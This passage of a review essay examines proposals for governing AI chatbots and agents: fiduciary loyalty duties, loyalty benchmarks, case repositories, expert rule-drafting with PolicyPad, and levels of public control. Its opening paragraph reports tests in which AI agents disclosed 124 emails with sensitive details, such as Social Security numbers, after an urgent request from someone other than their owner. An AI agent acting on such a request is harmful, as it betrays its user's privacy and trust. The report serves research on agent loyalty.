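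The later version by Cheong and colleagues adds that an AI agent can fail its user even when nobody profits from the failure. They cite tests by Shapira and colleagues in which AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive details, such as Social Security numbers, after someone other than the owner made an urgent-sounding request. Liability can push a company to prevent such failures only if the company knows how. Cheong and colleagues call for laws that divide responsibility among the companies involved, records that let investigators reconstruct what an agent did, and more candid disclosure of the agent's limitations.

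Other writers are more willing to use the concept. Genasci Smith and colleagues want developers and deployers to owe users a duty of loyalty, especially in areas like finance and healthcare. They also describe the AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft that Senator Mark Warner proposed in June 2026, which would forbid agents from benefiting their provider to the user's detriment. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) likewise places the duty on developers and holds that they can breach it even when no user suffers harm. That would remove one of Riley's difficulties in the MemoryMate scenario, where the product liability claim required a physical injury.

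These proposals are closer to Cheong's position than the title *Agents Aren't Agents* suggests, because she too wants to hold companies responsible. The main disagreement is over how much agency law can help do that. That disagreement would matter less if a legislature wrote the duty into a statute that companies could not waive.

Cheong has also worked on ways to measure loyalty. Consumer Reports' *Meet CR's 2025 Public Interest Tech Fellows* (2025) announced that she would develop benchmarks for it, and her CV credits two students with helping to build them. She does not appear to have published any results.

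Other researchers have released loyalty tests. *Loyal Agents* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 10,298 samples covering situations such as bargaining, seeking redress and giving financial advice. The Loyal Agents Initiative uses 47 scenarios in its *Loyal Agent Evals* and warns that the pass rates describe only them.

A loyalty benchmark is a collection of judged cases, because somebody has to decide in advance what a loyal agent would do in each one. That is easy when one price is lower than another, but harder when a user selling a house tells the agent to hide a crack in it.

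### Authority without a court

Courts have ways to deal with disagreement about earlier cases. A precedent can bind a judge who thinks it was wrong. Lower courts follow higher ones, and the legislature can override a decision by statute, except on constitutional questions.

*Case Repositories* proposes no comparable rule for choosing between conflicting cases. Suppose the public approves of a chatbot telling the man in the parking lot that he can decline to answer police questions, but rejects the same answer in a hit-and-run case because it helps someone evade the law. Then a new user who has been drinking scrapes a parked car and drives home. The new user's situation resembles both cases, which support opposite answers.

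Caputo thinks this is a basic weakness of the method. Following Sunstein, he argues that any two cases have countless similarities and differences, so the hard part is deciding which similarities matter. In the team's method, the experts decide, which Caputo says excludes other views before the public has taken part. He also objects that the developer still can't fully predict how a model will extend the cases to a new one. The legal-advice study raises a further concern, because lawyers have a financial interest in how much advice a chatbot may give.

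Caputo would drop the expert step. People would first choose principles, such as fairness, and a language model would generate cases that apply them. People would then judge whether each case was an example of fairness, and could explain why. Sometimes people who started from different principles would reach the same answer, which Sunstein calls an "incompletely theorized agreement". They may agree, for instance, that children need more protection online but disagree about why.

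This would make the repository more representative but also lose much of what the workshops contributed. Many members of the public would not know that a prosecutor could obtain a chatbot conversation. It seems better to let experts explain which facts have legal consequences, and let the public decide how much weight to give those facts.

Even a representative repository would need a source of authority. In *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024), Caputo describes a legal tradition in which a democratic authority makes general rules, and cases give those rules specific content over time. On this account, a judged case gets its authority from the rule it applies. If a company adopts a repository voluntarily, the judgments bind it only for as long as it chooses. That fits Cheong's view that the company should make the final decision, but it also makes the cases more like advice than precedent.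 A co-regulator could give the cases more force by requiring companies to justify departing from them.

The cases also lack some of what makes a court's decision useful. Caputo notes that American federal courts may not issue advisory opinions, which answer legal questions without a real dispute. GPT-4's variations are similarly hypothetical, and nobody with a stake in the outcome argues either side. Judges also give reasons, which help later courts see how far a decision extends, whereas the crowd workers mainly supply ratings. Asking the workers for reasons too would be an improvement at fairly low cost.

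Better cases would not remove the need for judgment. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, whom Caputo discusses, argued that every rule is unclear in some cases, where the judge must make a fresh choice. A judge makes that choice in public and a higher court can reverse it, whereas a chatbot makes it in a private conversation, under rules its provider wrote. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that ambiguities in such rules can disadvantage users. Caputo wants the public to deliberate about how models extend old cases to new ones. For that to work, someone outside the conversation would have to see a sample of the answers and be able to overrule them.

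## Who should help write the rules, and how much say they should have

Cheong and her co-authors have mostly asked professionals to help write the rules for chatbots. The lawyers in the legal-advice workshops listed factors a chatbot should consider, but didn't specify how each should change its answer. In a later project, experts wrote the rules themselves and tested them on a model.

### Drafting a rule and testing it

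In *PolicyPad*, Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025) describe the project and the software they built for it. From January to April 2024, OpenAI and a small group of outside researchers held 19 online workshops with nine mental health experts. The experts sorted sample user questions into categories, drafted rules for answering them, and voted on the drafts.

They had no model that followed the draft rules, so they couldn't see what the rules did. One expert warned that a rule that seems good "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize." *Policy Prototyping for LLMs* (2024), an earlier paper by Feng, Cheong and two co-authors, makes the same complaint about public-input exercises in general. People contribute their views but can't confirm that the result matches what they meant.

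PolicyPad is a shared document in which each expert has a private side panel showing sample conversations with a chatbot. The software gives the text of the document to a language model as instructions. Suppose three lawyers are working on the tenant's question about her deposit, and write that the model must not predict how a case will end. They regenerate the answer, and the model now refuses to discuss deposits at all. So they add that it should still explain the general law, and try again. One of them then continues the conversation as the tenant, pressing for a prediction, to see if the model still follows the rule. Each time they save the policy, the software updates the answers in all the sample conversations, so they can see if a rule that fixes one answer makes another worse.

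The experts can also rewrite the model's answer, and a second model then suggests a rule that would have produced a similar answer. In the tests, the experts accepted every suggestion, including some that one of them thought were slightly off. This saved them time, but it meant an AI drafted part of their policy.

To test PolicyPad, Feng and colleagues recruited 22 experts, ten in mental health and twelve in law, and put them in eight groups. Each group wrote one part of a policy with PolicyPad and another part with a baseline, spending 25 minutes on each. The baseline had the same editor and model, but no built-in sample conversations, suggested rules or checklist of what a good policy should do.

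The groups wrote 40 novel statements with PolicyPad (51.9% of their statements with that tool) and 10 with the baseline (18.2%). A statement counted as novel if it added something to OpenAI's Model Spec (the company's published policy on model behavior), a 2023 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, and the principles from Cheong's legal-advice study. GPT-4.1 screened each statement under three definitions of novelty, and two members of the research team made the final decision on those that passed all three.

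Many of the novel statements were practical. One legal group wanted the model to answer "what can I do" questions but refer "what should I do" questions to a lawyer. Another wanted it to find out the user's jurisdiction before giving a full answer. A mental health group wanted crisis hotlines to appear with little surrounding text.

Novel rules aren't necessarily better. When the experts rated policies by other groups in their field, they saw no significant difference between those written with PolicyPad and those written with the baseline, either in how well the policies covered important considerations or in how much the experts agreed with them. Novelty was also hard to judge. The two researchers who assessed it agreed only moderately before they discussed their differences. Because PolicyPad had several features that the baseline lacked, the comparison can't show which of them helped.

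The study provides little evidence about deployed products. The experts tested their policies by giving them as instructions to Llama 3.3, an open model, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic also train their models on such policies. No clients or patients used the resulting system. Feng and colleagues describe the policies as rough prototypes and leave it to others to make them ready for a product.

Choosing different experts might also produce different rules. Some lawyers thought it irresponsible for a model to recommend legal action, while others didn't mind, because a lawyer's professional duties don't bind an AI. Mental health experts considered empathy essential, but the lawyers didn't want it in legal answers. People rarely challenged others in their own group, and Feng and colleagues suspect this was partly out of politeness.

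Experts also have their own jobs to protect. Feng and colleagues consider it an advantage that therapists can write rules to stop a model from imitating them too closely. The advantage is less clear for someone who has been waiting months for a therapist. Some of the experts recognized this and concluded that a model acting as a therapist might be a reasonable stopgap.

### From public defenders to the public

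Professionals can also correct researchers' ideas about what a technology is for. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people who work or have worked in American public defense, which provides lawyers for defendants who can't afford one. Following the existing literature, the researchers first asked mainly about legal research, but they broadened their questions after early interviews showed that this was only part of the job.

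The defenders thought AI was most promising for reviewing evidence, such as long recordings and large digital files, and least promising for courtroom work and defense strategy, which depend on judgment and the relationship with the client. Most had never used AI professionally, and all worried about confidentiality. One wanted a "closed universe", a tool that would keep client data in-house.

The study also shows how hard it can be to recruit the right people. Cheong and colleagues wrote personally to more than 150 attorneys, but few responded. Princeton did not allow payments to government employees, and many defenders' offices did not allow staff to accept them. Overworked people may have the most to say about a tool meant to save them time, but they may be too busy to take part. The researchers did not interview the clients, whose freedom is at stake.

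Most of Cheong's own evidence comes from professionals like these. The main exception is *Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 295 people in the United States. The team recruited equal numbers from ten groups defined by ethnicity and age, so the sample was diverse but did not match the American population.

Participants read about "Tech-X", which resembled the generative AI of the time, and "Tech-X 10", a much more capable version five to ten years in the future. They listed tasks each could do and picked the one they thought would change most. They then described the benefits of developing AI for that task and the harms that might come from misuse or poor performance. Next, they described the harms and benefits of nobody ever developing it. Finally, they decided whether someone should develop it.

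Eighty-three percent of the participants answered yes. Each person was judging a use they had thought of themselves, so this does not mean that 83% approve of AI in general. Participants suggested many more uses in personal life than at work, and were most likely to reject the ones that affected work.

The harms of not developing an AI use predicted people's decisions better than the harms or benefits of developing it. Mun and colleagues conclude that risk assessments should consider both developing and not developing a use. This seems right, because a survey limited to the dangers of an AI doctor will overlook people who have no doctor. The size of the effect is less certain, because participants considered non-development just before they decided, which may have given it extra weight. Many of those who rejected their chosen use also thought that Tech-X should not exist, so their answers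 partly reflected a general attitude to AI.

*Particip-AI* shows that lay people can assess what AI should be used for, but it doesn't show whether they can write good rules for how a model should answer, because the survey didn't include that task.

### Why Cheong would not maximize participation

Cheong's doubts about giving the public more control come partly from taking part in an attempt to do so. In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI program chose ten teams from more than 860 applicants and funded them to develop ways for people to influence how AI behaves. Cheong and the computer scientist Amy Zhang received $100,000, which supported the legal-advice workshops and the case repository.

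In her dissertation, Cheong is fairly critical of the program, including her own part in it. The teams disagreed about whose input counted as democratic. Some worked with marginalized communities, some with the general public, and hers with professionals. Many projects never got much beyond the idea stage. Many also focused on the medium, such as by building AI moderators for group discussions, and she doubted that these would last.

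Cheong measures her legal-advice project against the "ladder of citizen participation" that Sherry Arnstein proposed in 1969, which rises from exercises that give citizens no real influence to full citizen control. She places the project in the middle, at "consultation", where people can speak but have no assurance that anyone will act on what they say. This is below "partnership", where they share in the decision. The project was also expensive, at $100 an hour for each expert, and she questions whether companies would follow expert advice that conflicted with their commercial interests.

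Cheong questions the assumption that giving participants more power is always better. She accepts that participation washing, or consulting people for appearance's sake, is a real problem, but she thinks that demanding more participation oversimplifies the issue and may get in the way of good policy. Someone has to choose between conflicting values, and she wants the company that provides the service to do it, because it understands the technical limits, the market and the regulations, and is responsible for complying with the law. In her view, the amount of participation should depend on the context, and it should inform the company's decision without replacing it.

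The company's knowledge is a good reason to involve it in writing the rules, but a weaker reason to let it decide what they are. Engineers could explain to a citizens' panel which rules a model can follow reliably, as civil servants explain to legislators what a budget can pay for.

Accountability is the better argument for letting the company decide. If a panel writes a rule and the rule hurts someone, it may be unclear who should answer for it, a problem Cheong had already encountered in her Korean study. But if existing law leaves as many harms without a remedy as she argues, the company may not have to answer for them either, and accountability is a poor reason to let it decide. So calibrated participation depends on the legal reforms she proposes elsewhere.

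### The participatory ceiling

Other researchers think participation is so weak in large part because companies are in control. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, reviewed efforts to involve outsiders in shaping foundation models, the general-purpose models on which developers build chatbots and other products. They used a four-step scale: consulting people, including them in discussions of design choices, collaborating with them, and letting them own the process.

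Projects that turn public input into rules, including many from the Democratic Inputs program, reached the second step in some respects but remained at the first in what was at stake and how people took part. People could comment on a model's behavior during a set period, but not on whether the company should build the model, what data to use or where to deploy it.

Suresh and colleagues call this limit the "participatory ceiling" and give two causes. A few companies own the models and have little incentive to share control. The models are also supposed to work everywhere, but participation works best when people can draw on what they know. A teacher can say a lot about an AI tutor in her own classroom, but less about whether respect matters more than clarity for all users. Suresh and colleagues add that a government or an open-source community running a universal model would face the second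 problem too.

Cheong and colleagues would move much of the participation closer to where AI is used. In one of their examples, patient groups pool recordings of different dialects to improve a tool that transcribes medical appointments, and check the tool for known biases. Patients and staff at each clinic then decide whether they want it. Nonprofits, unions or local governments could own the shared data and standards, so a company could not simply ignore them.

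Cheong would probably agree with much of this, since she also insists on context in her dissertation and her projects stay within particular professions. Going by her text, she would object to transferring control. She would likely ask who is responsible if the patient groups' standards let a dangerous error through, and point out that the company still has to comply with the law.

The clinic example also leaves out people like the tenant, who put their legal questions directly to a general-purpose chatbot. She doesn't go through a clinic or legal-aid office, so no local group can refuse the tool on her behalf. Outsiders can change the rules for the chatbot she uses only if the company lets them or a regulator requires it to.

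### Degrees of authority

Several of Cheong's collaborators are more optimistic about public control. Quan Ze Chen, Feng and Zhang co-wrote *Democratic AI is Possible* with others (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024). The paper sets out six levels of authority that a company or government could hand over to a democratic process, such as a citizens' assembly, whose members are usually chosen by lot to represent the population. It illustrates the levels with rules about how far an AI may try to persuade people.

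| Level | What the democratic process does | Example: rules on AI persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company writes the rules |
| 1 | Informs the decision | The public makes recommendations, which the company interprets |
| 2 | Specifies the decision | The company adopts the public's rules unless it amends or vetoes them by a procedure set in advance |
| 3 | Binds the company | The company must adopt the rules if this is feasible |
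| 4 | Starts automatically | A binding process begins whenever a preset condition is met, such as the release of a new model |
| 5 | Governs itself | Democratic bodies also decide when and how these processes take place |

Ovadya and colleagues don't recommend moving to a higher level in every case. They warn that binding a company to the decisions of a badly informed or unrepresentative group can be risky. They see a stronger case for sharing power when a decision affects third parties, when those people can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the cost.

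Cheong argues that participation should depend on the context, but she gives no clear test for how much power participants should have in a given context. The conditions above could supply one. Under them, the company and its legal experts might decide whether the chatbot should predict the outcome of a deposit dispute, since that rule mostly affects the person asking. The public has a much stronger claim to decide a rule about political persuasion, because that rule could affect an election, and therefore people who have never used the chatbot.

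Cheong wants the provider to make the final decision. Levels 1 and 2 allow this, so the real disagreement begins at Level 3. Level 3 makes exceptions for rules that are technically or legally infeasible, which partly addresses her concern. Judging from her dissertation, she would probably reply that many hard decisions involve conflicting values and are feasible either way, and that the company will face the consequences whoever decides.

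An outside body can bind a company, at least on narrow decisions. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, which Ovadya and colleagues place at Level 4, but it only advises on general policies, which they place at Level 1. Its members are outside experts, and Meta did not design the board to represent the public. Rules for model behavior are more like Meta's general policies, on which the company kept the final say.

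Level 2 seems to fit Cheong's position best. The company could still refuse a rule, but only through a procedure it had announced beforehand. This would make participation washing easier to detect and keep it clear who had decided.

### What public input has changed

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked members of the public how their models should behave. In Anthropic's 2023 exercise, Collective Constitutional AI, a roughly representative sample of about 1,000 American adults voted on principles for a model and proposed their own. Anthropic merged duplicates, adjusted the wording and trained a research model on the result. Suresh and colleagues object that the exercise kept principles with broad agreement and dropped contested ones, such as those on whether a model should put the individual or the collective good first. A developer most needs a legitimate way to decide these contested questions.

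Ovadya and colleagues say that one clause from the exercise was later used to train a deployed model, and they place the exercise at Level 1. One clause is a modest result, though more than many of the Democratic Inputs projects could report. It doesn't show how much the public's principles influence Anthropic's current models.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar effort with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of whom were in the United States. Without reading the Model Spec, participants ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying the Spec. Its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Disagreements were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

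The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support than it may seem. It measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec on prompts that OpenAI chose, and OpenAI acknowledges that training on human preferences had probably influenced that interpretation.

Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which went through internal review. OpenAI adopted some, deferred some, and rejected others for reasons of principle or feasibility. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected their views.

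Some of OpenAI's reasons for caution support Cheong's argument. Participants judged single conversations, so they had little reason to consider whether a permissive rule would allow large-scale political manipulation. A company that sees how people use its product is better placed to notice this risk. But participants could also have considered it if OpenAI had given them the information and time to discuss it, as a citizens' assembly would.

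OpenAI still makes the decisions internally. According to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and a group of staff from different departments approves the final version. OpenAI credits public feedback with many changes since the first version in 2024, but that includes feedback forms and published criticism as well as organized exercises. It also compares the Spec to a constitution supplemented by case law, which is close to how Cheong and her co-authors think about rules and cases, but OpenAI both writes the constitution and decides the cases.

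This is still Level 1 under Ovadya and colleagues' definitions. OpenAI explained afterwards why it had set aside some of the public's proposals. To reach Level 2, it would have to commit to its grounds for refusing proposals before seeing them.
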